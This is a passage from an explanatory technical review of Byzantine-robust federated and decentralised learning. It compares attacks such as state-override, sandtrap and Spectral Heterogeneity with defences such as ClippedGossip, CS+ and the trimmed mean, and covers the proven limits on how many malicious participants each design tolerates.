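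Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, can block the calculation by letting a peer learn only the sum of its neighbours' updates. But Pasquini and colleagues show that two cooperating attackers can get around it if their sets of neighbours differ only by the victim. They subtract one sum from the other to get the victim's update.

The sandtrap attack of Raynal and colleagues is state-override with the victim's own model as the target. Averaging gives the victim back the model it started with, so it learns only from its own data. The forged update sent to the victim is the same as in Dissensus with ε = 1, but the attacker sends everyone else the average of the honest updates without the victim's, so that they can carry on training together. In the table, D receives 6, the average of B, C and D, and moves towards the others while A, the victim, stays at 0.

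ClippedGossip shortens these forged updates, so the attacker can't replace a model in one round, but it doesn't change their direction. When the honest peers roughly agree, a state-override update points from the victim's model straight towards the target. The attacker can therefore send one every round and move its neighbours' models a little each time, and they pass the change on to their own neighbours.

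### How well clipping held up in 2023

Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks against ClippedGossip with eight honest users and one attacker who could see every message. The users trained a small image-recognition network on MNIST, divided by digit, for 300 epochs, exchanging models once per epoch. On the torus, a three-by-three grid whose opposite edges connect, everyone had four neighbours. On the dumbbell, a single link joined two groups of four honest users, and the attacker was connected to the two users who shared that link.

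The target for state-override was a model with all parameters set to zero. The table gives the honest users' average final accuracy, except in the sandtrap victim's column.

| Network and radius | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap: victim | Sandtrap: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, fixed at 1 | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, ideal | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
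| Dumbbell, fixed at 1 | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

State-override overwrote every user's model within 150 epochs, reducing accuracy to chance level for ten digits. On the dumbbell network with the ideal radius, the squared distance between the target and the models of the attacker's neighbours fell from 82 to 1 in 30 epochs, and by epoch 60 it was below 0.01 for all users. The attack was somewhat faster on the torus network, where the attacker had four neighbours instead of two and a weight of 1/5 instead of 1/6 in each neighbour's average.

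More surprisingly, the attack was faster with the ideal radius than with the fixed one. Raynal and colleagues found that the attacker could enlarge the ideal radius by pulling its neighbours away from the other honest users. This increased the distances used to calculate the radius, and the larger radius let the attacker pull harder. Early in training, the radius was up to a thousand times its value without an attack. All users start from the same model, so the normal radius is probably very small at that point, which inflates the ratio. The weakness is still real, because the formula excludes malicious users but includes honest users whose models the attacker has already moved.

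The sandtrap attack left its victims with 9.0% to 23.5% accuracy, about what a model scores if it recognises only one or two digits. The other participants were supposed to train normally, but on the torus with the ideal radius their accuracy fell from 83.9% to 62.1%. Part of this loss must come from missing the victim's digits. Raynal and colleagues don't report accuracy for a run in which the victim left, so it isn't possible to say how much the attacker added to the loss.

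On the dumbbell, the victim was also one end of the only honest link between the two groups, so isolating it cut the groups off from each other. With the fixed radius, the three remaining users in the victim's group averaged 24.7%, compared with 45.2% in the other group.

These results show that ClippedGossip can fail badly against a single attacker, but they don't contradict its proof. Raynal and colleagues say their set-up meets all the assumptions about the network and the parameters. However, the guarantee by He and colleagues that clipping brings peers closer together applies only if attackers have less than 1/32 (about 3%) of the mixing weight around every honest peer, and the limit is even lower on sparse networks. The attacker here had 17% to 20%.

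The all-zero target was also probably easier to reach and hold than most. In a network with hidden layers, if every parameter is zero, so is almost every gradient, so honest training does little to pull users away once they get there. An all-zero model is also useless, so any user who tested it would notice. A more worrying attack would install an accurate model with a backdoor. Raynal and colleagues argue that state-override makes this possible, and the algebra proves it for plain averaging, but they didn't test it in their experiment with clipping.

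They also didn't run these attacks against a server that uses clipping. A malicious client could gradually shift the model there too. With nine equally weighted clients and a fixed clipping radius of 1, it could move the shared model, and therefore every client, by 1/9 in each round. On the torus, the attacker could move each of its four neighbours by 1/5. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much of the damage came from having no server. Of the two attacks, only sandtrap has no federated counterpart.

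The test also covered only one defence, on one small task, and it left out the practical radius that He and colleagues recommend. Rules that discard outliers might handle state-override better than clipping, because an attacker usually has to send an extreme update to cancel several honest neighbours. Clipping shortens such an update to the maximum permitted length but keeps it, whereas trimming may remove it.

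### Splitting the network at its weakest point

Gaucher and colleagues tested newer defences and an attack called Spectral Heterogeneity, which is intended to do more lasting damage than Dissensus. Dissensus increases the differences between direct neighbours as much as possible in the next exchange, without accounting for later rounds. Mixing removes some of those differences quickly, so Spectral Heterogeneity increases the kind of disagreement that mixing takes longest to remove.

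To find it, the attacker uses the Laplacian of the honest network, a matrix that converts the peers' models into each peer's weighted difference from its neighbours. Its eigenvectors are patterns of disagreement that mixing shrinks without changing their shape. Each round multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, where η is the size of the mixing step. The pattern that shrinks most slowly is the Fiedler vector, which has the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, μ₂, the network's algebraic connectivity. Its positive and negative entries typically divide the network into two groups with few links between them.

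If v is the Fiedler vector, scaled to length one, the attacker sends peer i

$$x_{b \to i} = x_i + \zeta_i\, v_i \sum_{k\ \text{honest}} v_k\, x_k$$

The sum measures how far apart the two groups already are. The sign of v_i determines which way to push peer i, and the scale ζ_i controls how hard to push.

Without E, the five-person ring is a chain from A to D, and its Fiedler vector is roughly (−0.65, −0.27, 0.27, 0.65). The attack therefore pushes A and B one way and C and D the other, although E can reach only A and D directly. With weights of one third, this pattern keeps about 80% of its size in each round of mixing, and the next slowest pattern to fade keeps 33%. After five rounds, 34% of the first pattern remains, but only 0.4% of the second.

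On a chain this short, Dissensus would push A and D in the same directions as Spectral Heterogeneity. The two attacks differ more when each group is large and tightly connected. Once the members of a group agree with one another, most of the differences that Dissensus amplifies are small, but Spectral Heterogeneity still pushes the whole group away from the other.

Gaucher and colleagues tested Spectral Heterogeneity on 26 honest peers in two fully connected groups of 13, where each peer also had eight links to the other group. They trained on MNIST for 300 rounds and varied the number of malicious neighbours per honest peer from 1 to 11. ClippedGossip used a practical clipping radius based on the nearest neighbours. Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted ClippedGossip and two rules that discard outliers more than Dissensus did, and more than an attack from federated learning that hides within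 the normal spread of honest updates. Only CS+, a newer clipping rule that sets its radius differently, was highly resilient.

Each attacker in these tests searched for the scale that caused the largest error in the defence it faced. Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack can make a trimming rule look safer than it is, because the rule removes every malicious update. Their own learning experiments also have limits. They ran each one with a single random seed, and on CIFAR-10 a higher training loss under Dissensus or Spectral Heterogeneity didn't always mean lower accuracy on new images.

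The CS+ experiments didn't include state-override or sandtrap. CS+ should at least avoid the weakness of a fixed radius, since its radius shrinks as a peer and its neighbours come to agree. The experiments don't show how it would cope with an attacker who pulls honest peers towards a chosen model over hundreds of rounds, as in the 2023 tests.

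## How robust is the server that peers are compared with?

A malicious client can also shift a server's model a little in every round, so we can't judge the gap between the two designs from the failures of ClippedGossip alone. Federated learning is most robust when an honest server receives every client's update in every round and applies a good robust rule. Even that server has a breakdown point of at most one half and an error floor.

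### The smallest error a server can guarantee

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues grade an aggregation rule by comparing its error with the spread of the honest updates. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any set S containing n − f of them,

$$\|F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality must hold for every set that could be the honest one. A smaller κ means a better rule. When A to D held 0, 3, 6 and 9, E moved the trimmed mean from 4.5 to 6. The squared error was 2.25 and the average squared spread was 11.25, so the error was 0.2 times the spread in that case.

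No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which can be proved using only reports of 0 and 1. Suppose five clients, one of them malicious, report 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the malicious client sent the 1, the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. But if the malicious client sent one of the zeros, the honest average is 1/4 and the average squared spread is 3/16, so the answer 0 has a squared error of 1/16, a third of the spread. If two of four clients are malicious and the reports are 0, 0, 1 and 1, the rule would have to return both 0 and 1, because either pair could be the honest one, so fewer than half of the clients can be malicious.

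The same fraction appears in the error floor. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient smaller than

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

As before, G² is the fixed part of the spread between honest gradients, and B² is the rate at which the spread grows with the overall squared gradient. They also proved that, over a long run of gradient descent with a robust rule, the average squared gradient is at most κG²/(1 − κB²). With the smallest possible κ, this bound is four times the floor.

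| | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible κ | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Floor for any algorithm, B = 0 | 0.03 G² | 0.19 G² |
| Guarantee with the smallest κ, B = 0 | 0.125 G² | 0.75 G² |
| Floor for any algorithm, B = 1 | 0.04 G² | 0.75 G² |
| Guarantee with the smallest κ, B = 1 | 0.14 G² | 3 G² |

Raising the malicious share from 10% to 30% makes the floor 6 times higher when B is 0. When B is 1, the floor becomes 21 times higher, because 30% is then close to the breakdown point of one third. Known rules also have weaker guarantees than the table shows. The proven κ of the trimmed mean is 0.84 with 10% malicious clients and 7.9 with 30%, roughly 7 to 10 times the minimum.

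In experiments, the practical limit on attackers was also below half when clients' data differed greatly. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients images of a single MNIST digit and added between one and nine attackers. All four robust rules they tried failed with four or more attackers, which is when attackers exceed a quarter of the clients.

Some popular rules do badly even with very few attackers. Suppose five honest clients send −1 and five send 1, so their average is 0. One attacker who also sends 1 moves the median to 1. The geometric median and Krum, a rule that picks the update closest to its neighbours, have the same weakness.

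Nearest-neighbour mixing, which *Fixing by Mixing* proposes, reduces this problem by first replacing each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. In the example, each 1 becomes 0.2 and each −1 becomes 0, so the median is 0.2 instead of 1.

Allouah and colleagues tested the method with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very unevenly divided MNIST data. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

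| Rule at the server | Alone | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

With the same server and the same number of attackers, the choice of rule made a difference of almost 70 percentage points. A comparison between a server and peers can therefore favour either side if that side uses a much better rule. Even the best combination lost 19 points in the worst case, so attackers can still do substantial harm when the server is honest and has complete information.

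### When only some clients take part

A server that trains on phones usually can't wait for every client, so it draws a random sample in each round. A sample can contain a much larger share of attackers than the whole population. If the server drew only one client per round, any attacker it drew would control the model for that round. If 10% of clients were malicious, the chance of drawing no attackers in 500 rounds would be 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²³.

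Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the sample must be. Let b of the n clients be malicious, and suppose that the server samples n̂ clients in each of T rounds with a rule designed for at most b̂ attackers. With probability at least p, no sample exceeds b̂ if

$$\hat{n} \ge \min\left\{n,\ \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\hat{b}/\hat{n},\, b/n)}\right\}$$

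$$D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

D measures how unusual it would be to draw a malicious share of α when the true share is β. Unusual shares are less likely in larger samples, but more rounds give them more chances to occur.

In one of their experiments, 15 of 150 clients were malicious and training lasted 500 rounds. They calculated that, for a 99% chance of success, the server had to sample at least 26 clients and allow for 11 attackers among them. The server therefore had to prepare for 42% of the sampled clients to be malicious, although only 10% of all clients were.

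That allowance is cautious, because an exact calculation shows that nine would be enough for the same 99%. A sample of 26 contains 2.6 attackers on average, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 500 samples contains seven or more, which is at least 27% of the sample.

In tests on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, 30 of the 150 clients were malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, even with nearest-neighbour mixing and the trimmed mean. The formula is again conservative, guaranteeing success only when the server samples at least 57 clients per round.

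Sampling also raises the error bound, which now depends on b̂/n̂ instead of b/n. For a rule that allows for 11 attackers among 26 sampled clients, the smallest possible κ is 11/(26 − 22), or 2.75, compared with 0.125 when all 150 clients take part. The actual damage should increase by much less than this factor of 22, because most samples contain only two or three attackers.

A server can reduce the problem by sampling more clients, but each further increase helps less. If 200 of 1,000 clients are malicious, sampling about 200 clients brings the error bound to the same order of magnitude as with full participation.

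Sampling also makes it harder to use past updates to recognise attackers or to average out random noise, because the server may receive only a few updates from each client. Allouah and colleagues found that more training on each client between rounds can partly compensate. Accuracy under the stronger attacks improved when they increased this training from 5 steps to 35.

*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* points out that the same increase in the malicious share occurs when peers draw random neighbours, though each honest peer then draws its own sample.

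### When encryption hides the updates

Most robust rules require access to each update separately, but an update can reveal private data. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum, so the server can't sort them, measure the distances between them or discard the extreme ones. If clients A to D send 0, 3, 6 and 9 and client E sends 4,982, the server receives only the total, 5,000. That total might look suspicious, but the server can't identify which client caused it.

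A server can still limit the size of each update. In RoFL, one of the systems Raynal and Troncoso studied, each client attaches a cryptographic proof that its update is no larger than a chosen limit. The server can check the proof without seeing the update, so it could feasibly enforce the limit that Raynal and colleagues assume.

A size limit gives less protection than a rule with access to every update. If the limit is 12, E can move the plain average of the five values anywhere from 1.2 to 6, while the trimmed mean stays between 3 and 6 even with no limit. A larger group of attackers can also push in the same direction while keeping each update within the limit. If the server sets no limit and can only average, its breakdown point is zero.

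One compromise is to hide updates only within groups, so that the server receives one sum per group and applies a robust rule to the sums. Suppose 100 clients form ten groups of ten. One attacker can spoil the sum for its whole group, so five attackers in five different groups can spoil half of the sums. If the server received every update separately, attackers would need to control 50 clients to spoil half of the updates. Using smaller groups lets the system tolerate more attackers but hides less about each client.

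Researchers are still working on better ways to combine privacy and robustness. *DSFL* (2025) combines group-based secure aggregation with two servers, and *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) addresses private aggregation when clients' data differ. Without such a protocol, a server can't offer both the privacy of secure aggregation and the robustness guarantees of rules that inspect every update. Peers face the same choice when they hide their updates from their neighbours.

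### When the server may be malicious

None of these guarantees hold if an attacker controls the server, because clients accept its model without checking it. A malicious server can also send each client a different model, which is a malicious peer's main advantage, without being limited to a peer's weight or reach.

Whether federated learning is safer overall therefore depends partly on the chance, q, that someone compromises the server. Let a be the average share of honest clients whose models attackers ruin when the server is honest, and let p be the corresponding share of honest peers in a decentralised network. A compromised server ruins every client's model, so the expected shares are

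$$\text{federated: } q+(1-q)a \qquad\qquad \text{decentralised: } p$$

Federated learning does worse on this measure when q is greater than (p − a)/(1 − a).

For illustration, suppose each design has 90 honest participants and ten malicious ones. An honest server protects all its clients, so a is 0, while attackers ruin an average of 5% of the honest peers' models. The expected numbers of ruined models are then:

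| Chance of a compromised server | With a server | Among peers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 18 | 4.5 |

The two designs are equal at 5%. The server is better below that and the peers are better above it.

The ranking also depends on which outcome matters. If each honest peer has a separate 5% chance of getting a ruined model, there is a 99% chance that at least one does, but almost no chance that all 90 do. With a server, both chances equal q. Someone who wants to protect every participant would therefore prefer the server even at q = 20%, while someone who mainly fears losing all the models at once would prefer the peers even at q = 1%.

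The assumption that peers fail separately favours decentralised learning. When Raynal and colleagues tested state-override against ClippedGossip, it spread through the whole network. In that case p is close to 1, so peers have no advantage at any value of q. Peers may also all run the same software, so an attacker who compromises its developer could control every peer. For a fair comparison, q should include only the risks that disappear when participants remove the server.

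### Can a filter protect participants without limiting what they learn?

Raynal and Troncoso argue that even an honest server with full information can't do what users expect of a robust rule. They divide most existing rules into two groups. Distance-based filters accept an update if it is close enough to a reference, such as the other updates or the recipient's own model. Behaviour-based filters test how an update changes the model's performance on examples the recipient holds.

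They describe the conflict with two games. In the robustness game, a challenger produces one harmless update and one malicious update, and shows the player one of them. The player has a sample of data and perhaps other information, such as other participants' updates, and must say whether the update is malicious. In the learning game, the player must use only its own data to produce a model almost as good as one trained on the whole range of possible data. A player's learning potential is how much better it would do in the learning game if it had everyone's data instead of only its own.

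For distance-based filters, they prove that a participant who always wins the robustness game can also win the learning game alone. They argue that a perfect filter contains all the knowledge needed to train, because its owner could generate possible updates, keep those that pass, and build a good model without help. They acknowledge that this search would be inefficient, so the result is about what the participant knows and doesn't offer a practical way to train.

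The theorem rules out a perfect filter for anyone who still has something to learn, but it allows for one that keeps the damage small. Raynal and Troncoso argue that small damage adds up, because if a filter accepts changes of up to δ per round, an attacker can move the model a distance d in about d/δ rounds.

That argument leaves out the honest participants, who can pull the model back. Suppose the honest loss is θ²/2, so its gradient is θ, and the rule lets attackers shift each gradient by at most √κ·G. They can push the model away from 0 only until the honest gradient is as large as their shift, at θ = √κ·G. The squared gradient there is κG², which equals the guarantee in the first table for B = 0. If the honest gradients spread out fast enough as the model moves away that κB² reaches 1, the attackers' permitted shift always exceeds the honest gradient, so they can push the model arbitrarily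 far.

Researchers in both lines of work therefore agree that attackers can do some damage when honest participants' data differ, but they disagree about whether limited damage is acceptable. Raynal and Troncoso consider it unacceptable in health care and self-driving cars, but possibly acceptable in advertising. A small squared gradient also doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a backdoor may have little effect on the average loss.

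### The tests of distance-based filters

Raynal and Troncoso attacked three distance-based rules, again using a model of all zeros as the target. The earlier example of state-override against Multi-Krum comes from this test. Multi-Krum and RoFL ran at a server, and ClippedGossip ran on a complete network. In the MNIST test, two of the 20 participants were malicious and training lasted 50 epochs. When participants' data differed, they failed to learn under any of the three rules, and no rule stopped the attack. When the data were similar, participants learned and the attack was slower, but it still moved the models towards zero.

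They then varied the radius δ in ClippedGossip. With a radius of 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 epochs, but participants learned nothing even without an attack. With a radius of 5, participants learned quickly without an attack, but attackers took over the models in just under 50 epochs. A radius of 1 gave intermediate results for both learning and resistance to attack.

A radius calculated from all the received updates was no safer. Attackers had been able to enlarge the ideal radius in the 2023 tests, and they could enlarge this one almost threefold. This formula isn't the practical one that He and colleagues recommend.

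Two further tests used applications from published work:

| | Diabetes diagnosis | Steering a car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10, two malicious | 11, one malicious |
| Data | Similar for everyone | Similar for everyone |
| Error under attack | 32% wrong | About 0.25 |
| Best or final error in the original work | 32% wrong | 0.107 |
| What the models predicted | "No diabetes" for every patient | 0° with a server; angles far too small among peers |

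The steering error is the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes extra weight. The diabetes result shows how an error rate can make a useless model look better than it is. Most patients in the test data didn't have diabetes, so a model that never detects the disease is still right 68% of the time.

The tests don't show how much of this damage the attack caused. The original diabetes system did no better than always answering "no", so it may have learned little even without attackers. The steering test ran for 300 epochs, but Raynal and Troncoso compared it with an original result after 3,000. An attack-free run of the same length would have made both comparisons clearer.

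Raynal and Troncoso didn't test the trimmed mean or nearest-neighbour mixing, which did best in the experiments by Allouah and colleagues. Those experiments didn't include the state-override attack. The evidence therefore shows that a server with a weak rule can fail against one or two attackers, but not how a server with a stronger rule would do against state-override.

### Testing updates on private data

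Raynal and Troncoso's second theorem is that, for behaviour-based filters, a participant's ability to recognise bad updates is proportional to its ability to learn alone. They reason that both depend on how well the participant's data represent the full task. A hospital that has never treated a disease can't tell whether an update makes the model worse at recognising it, but this is also the disease it most needs to learn about from others.

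The proof sketch supports a link between the two abilities better than it supports the claim that they are strictly proportional. Testing a model usually takes much less data than training one. With 100 suitable test images, a participant can measure an accuracy of 90% to within about six percentage points, which is enough to detect a ruined model, but training an accurate model on those images is much harder. A small test set could still miss a backdoor or a slight loss of accuracy.

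Raynal and Troncoso tested the idea with ten participants on MNIST. Nine each held 5% to 15% of the training images, and the tenth judged their updates with one of two behaviour-based filters. As the tenth participant received more data, its judgements improved and it had less to learn from the others. When it had images of only two of the ten digits, half of the updates it accepted made the model worse. Its judgements improved sharply only once it had images of eight digits.

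These filters accepted about a third of the harmful updates when the participant held a representative tenth of the data. In that test, "harmful" meant only that an update scored worse than the reference on the full dataset, so many of the harmful updates they accepted may have done very little damage.

The results were similar when a server did the evaluation. The server has no private data, so it would need public examples or examples from its clients, and collecting clients' data would defeat part of the purpose of federated learning. If the server had enough good examples to evaluate reliably, it could train the model itself and send it to everyone.

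## How many malicious neighbours can a fixed network withstand?

An honest server that receives updates from every client can offer some robustness guarantee as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious. On a fixed network, the number of malicious peers that can be tolerated also depends on which peers are linked. Gaucher and colleagues derived a condition that applies to any network whose honest peers remain connected. It compares the number of a peer's malicious neighbours with how well the honest peers are connected to one another.

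### The two numbers in the condition

The honest subgraph is the network without the malicious peers and their links. Its Laplacian is the matrix with each peer's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of neighbours, and 0 elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and corresponds to all peers holding the same value. The second-smallest is the algebraic connectivity, μ₂. If all honest peers are neighbours, μ₂ equals the number of honest peers. If they form two large groups with few links between them, μ₂ is small, however many links there are within each group.

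The other number, b, is the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest peer has. If links have different weights, b is instead the largest total weight of any honest peer's links to malicious neighbours, but every link in this section has a weight of one unless stated otherwise. Both numbers depend on where the attackers are, so the same network can be safe with some placements and unsafe with others. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* points out that if attackers can choose their positions, the only safe value for b is the total number of attackers.

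Gaucher and colleagues call an algorithm r-robust if, for some r below 1 and any starting models x_i, every honest peer ends with a model x_i⁺ such that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i^+-\bar{x}_H\|^2 \le r\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar{x}_H\|^2$$

Here x̄_H is the average of the honest starting models. Peers who ignore all their neighbours achieve r = 1, so the definition only requires that communicating does more good than harm.

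### One round of robust gossip

In the algorithm they analyse, each peer applies a robust rule F to the differences between its neighbours' models and its own:

$$x_i^+ = x_i + \eta\, F\big(\{x_j-x_i : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\big)$$

The step size η is at most 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian. If F is a plain sum, the update is ordinary gossip averaging. If F is a robust rule, its squared error relative to the honest sum is at most ρb times the sum of the squared honest differences, so a smaller ρ means a better rule.

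The main practical clipping rule is CS+, which did best against the Spectral Heterogeneity attack. Each peer sorts the differences between its neighbours' models and its own by length, then shortens the longest 2b to the length of the shortest among them, where b is the maximum number of malicious neighbours. At most b of these 2b differences are malicious, so at least b are honest. After clipping, no malicious difference is longer than those honest differences were before it.

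Suppose A, B, C and D hold 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a complete network, and E sends 1,000 to everyone. With b = 1, each peer clips its two longest differences to the length of the second longest. A's differences from B, C and D are 3, 6 and 9, so it clips its difference from E, 1,000, to 9. With a step size of 1/4, A moves to (3 + 6 + 9 + 9)/4 = 6.75.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
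| Start | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11.25 |
| 1 | 6.75 | 6 | 6 | 6.75 | 3.66 |
| 2 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.56 | 4.25 |

After the second round the honest peers agree, so the radius is zero and E has no further influence.

Gaucher and colleagues proved that one round multiplies the average squared error by at most

$$1-\eta\,(\mu_2-2\rho b)$$

Mixing reduces the error by at least a share ημ₂, and the attackers can add back at most 2ρbη. One round is therefore guaranteed to reduce the error if 2ρb < μ₂. CS+ has ρ = 2, so it needs 4b < μ₂. In the example, 4b and μ₂ both equal 4, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. The error still fell by two thirds because E's attack wasn't the worst possible, whereas the theorem covers every attack and every set of starting values.

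### Why a second round can increase the error

The second round brought the peers into agreement but increased their squared error from 3.66 to 4.25. E had already raised the honest average from 4.5 to 6.375, and the second round raised it to 6.56. Further mixing can't undo this, because the peers no longer hold the values they started with. A server using the trimmed mean would have returned 6 to everyone in one step, with a squared error of 2.25.

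To describe many rounds, let δ = 2ρb/μ₂ and let γ = μ₂/μ_max, the spectral gap. With the largest permitted step size, each round multiplies the variance among honest peers by at most 1 − γ(1 − δ), so they eventually agree. But their average may have moved by then, and its squared distance from the original average is at most

$$\frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}\;\text{Var}_H(x^0)$$

where the last factor is the variance at the start.

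For example, if ten of 100 participants on a complete network are malicious, δ is 0.44 for CS+, so the average squared error after one round is at most 0.44 times the starting variance. With the same number of attackers, κ for a server can be as low as 0.125, and all its clients hold the same model. If the peers continue until they agree, a sharper version of the bound allows a final squared error of four times the starting variance, which would be worse than never communicating. This bound guarantees that full agreement leaves peers on a complete network better off only if fewer than one participant in 17 is malicious.

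The bound assumes the worst possible shift in every round, always in the same direction, so the real damage may be much smaller. In the five-person example, the final error was still well below the starting variance. The problem is more serious on a sparse network, where peers need more rounds to agree.

### What no rule can guarantee

Gaucher and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can be r-robust on every network with a given μ₂ and b if 2b is at least μ₂. The proof uses a construction they call Two Worlds, which has three groups of m peers. Each peer is linked to everyone else in its own group and to k peers in each of the other two. One group is malicious, but the honest peers don't know which. Every honest peer therefore has k malicious neighbours, and the honest subgraph has μ₂ = 2k, so 2b equals μ₂.

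Suppose group 1 holds 0, and hears 0 from group 2 and 6 from group 3. If group 3 is malicious, the honest peers already agree on 0, so their starting error is zero and an r-robust algorithm must leave them there. Group 1 can't tell whether group 3 is malicious, so it must stay at 0 whenever it receives these messages. Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold 0 and 6, while group 3 tells group 1 that it holds 0 and group 2 that it holds 6. By the same reasoning, neither group can move, so they never get closer to their average of 3.

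Giving everyone more honest neighbours within their own group doesn't help. The argument still holds when m = 1,000 and k = 1, where each honest peer has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one malicious neighbour. However, this construction requires the attackers to make up a third of all participants and to send inconsistent updates, so a protocol that prevents inconsistent updates can change the limit.

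An earlier impossibility result by He and colleagues needs only one attacker. Two groups of equal size, each fully connected internally, share a single link, and the attacker has one link to each group. Group A holds 0. In the first case, group B also holds 0 and the attacker pretends to represent a third group that holds 1, so the honest average is 0. In the second case, B holds 1 and the attacker's fake group holds 0, so the honest average is 0.5. A receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. The argument assumes that peers don't know the full map of the network, which would show them that the attacker's group doesn't exist.

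Gaucher and colleagues prove that no guarantee based only on μ₂ and b is possible once 2b reaches μ₂. This doesn't mean every such network fails, and they note that other properties of a network might support a guarantee.

### One third for peers, one half for a server

On a complete network, μ₂ equals the number of honest peers and b is the number of attackers, so the condition 2b < μ₂ means that fewer than one third of participants are malicious. This matches older results in distributed computing. With a central server, the limit is one half.

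Part of this difference comes from the definitions. An r-robust algorithm must improve on the starting error. A server that returns one shared model can't guarantee that either when a third of its clients are malicious, because its smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), reaches 1 when f is n/3.

But on a complete network, a server does offer an advantage when between a third and a half of participants are malicious. It can still give everyone the same model and keep that model's squared error below a fixed multiple of the honest spread, while peers without a server can't guarantee both. The Two Worlds argument rules out that guarantee for any fixed multiple, because any multiple of a zero starting error is still zero.

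### How close known rules come to the limit

Besides CS+, Gaucher and colleagues analysed GTS, which discards the b longest differences and adds up the rest. Both GTS and ClippedGossip with its ideal radius have ρ = 4. A clipping rule given the identities of the honest neighbours could achieve ρ = 1, matching the theoretical limit. It is an open question whether a practical rule can do the same.

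Wu, Chen and Ling (2022) introduced iterative outlier scissor (IOS) in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*. Each peer computes a weighted average of its own model and those it received, then discards whichever model, other than its own, is farthest from that average. It does this once for each malicious neighbour it expects.

Wu and colleagues designed IOS to avoid two problems that arise when peers use rules designed for a server. Many of these rules don't bring peers to agreement even when everyone is honest, and many give some honest peers more influence than others. In a test with ten honest and two malicious participants on a random network, the coordinate-wise median, geometric median and Krum did poorly, while IOS had the highest accuracy.

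The table compares what the proofs guarantee. The last two columns show the result of applying each condition to a complete network of 100 participants and to a test network with 26 honest peers and μ₂ = 16.

| Rule | Condition | Most attackers among 100 | Most malicious neighbours, test network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any rule | 2b < μ₂ | 33 | 7 |
| CS+ | 4b < μ₂ | 19 | 3 |
| GTS | 8b < μ₂ | 11 | 1 |
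| ClippedGossip, ideal radius | 8b < μ₂ | 11 | 1 |
| IOS | 8b√\|H\| ≤ μ₂ | 1 | 0 |

In a complete network, no rule can withstand more than one third of participants being malicious. The limit is one fifth for CS+ and one ninth for GTS and ClippedGossip. For IOS, the limit falls as the network grows, because its condition includes the number of honest peers.

A rule may tolerate more attackers than anyone has proved. The original proof for ClippedGossip covers only about 3% malicious weight on a complete network, and the newer analysis extends this to one ninth without changing the algorithm. The proven limit for CS+ has also risen. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) had already studied the same way of setting the radius, but its proof required b/μ_max to be at most γ²/4. The newer condition, 4b < μ₂, is equivalent to b/μ_max < γ/4, which allows about three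 times as many malicious neighbours if γ is 1/3.

The 2024 paper also shows why each peer needs its own radius. Suppose one honest peer holds 1, all the others hold 0, and the attackers also send 0. With a single radius for the whole network, the rule must clip at least as many links as the attackers control, or an attacker could send an unlimited update. But only the links of the peer holding 1 connect different values. If the attackers control more links than that peer has honest neighbours, the radius falls to zero and no peer's value changes.

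All these conditions assume that every message arrives on time. Without that assumption, an attacker could stall its neighbours by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues show that peers can proceed without waiting for up to b late messages, but the proven condition for CS+ then becomes 8b < μ₂. On a complete network, this means that fewer than one ninth of the peers can be malicious.

### The test at μ₂ = 16

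CS+ resisted the Spectral Heterogeneity attack on the test network with 26 honest peers. This network consists of the two honest groups from the Two Worlds construction, with m = 13 and k = 8, so the theoretical limit applies to it. At b = 8, no algorithm can be r-robust if the attackers form the third group.

The MNIST experiments went up to b = 11 malicious neighbours, although the CS+ guarantee ends at three. Gaucher and colleagues also tested averaging without training, running 100 rounds with each of six random seeds. Two groups of honest peers started near +5 and −5 in the first of five coordinates. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory ranks the rules correctly and that some rules, including the nearest-neighbour method that GTS generalises, fail before the theoretical limit.

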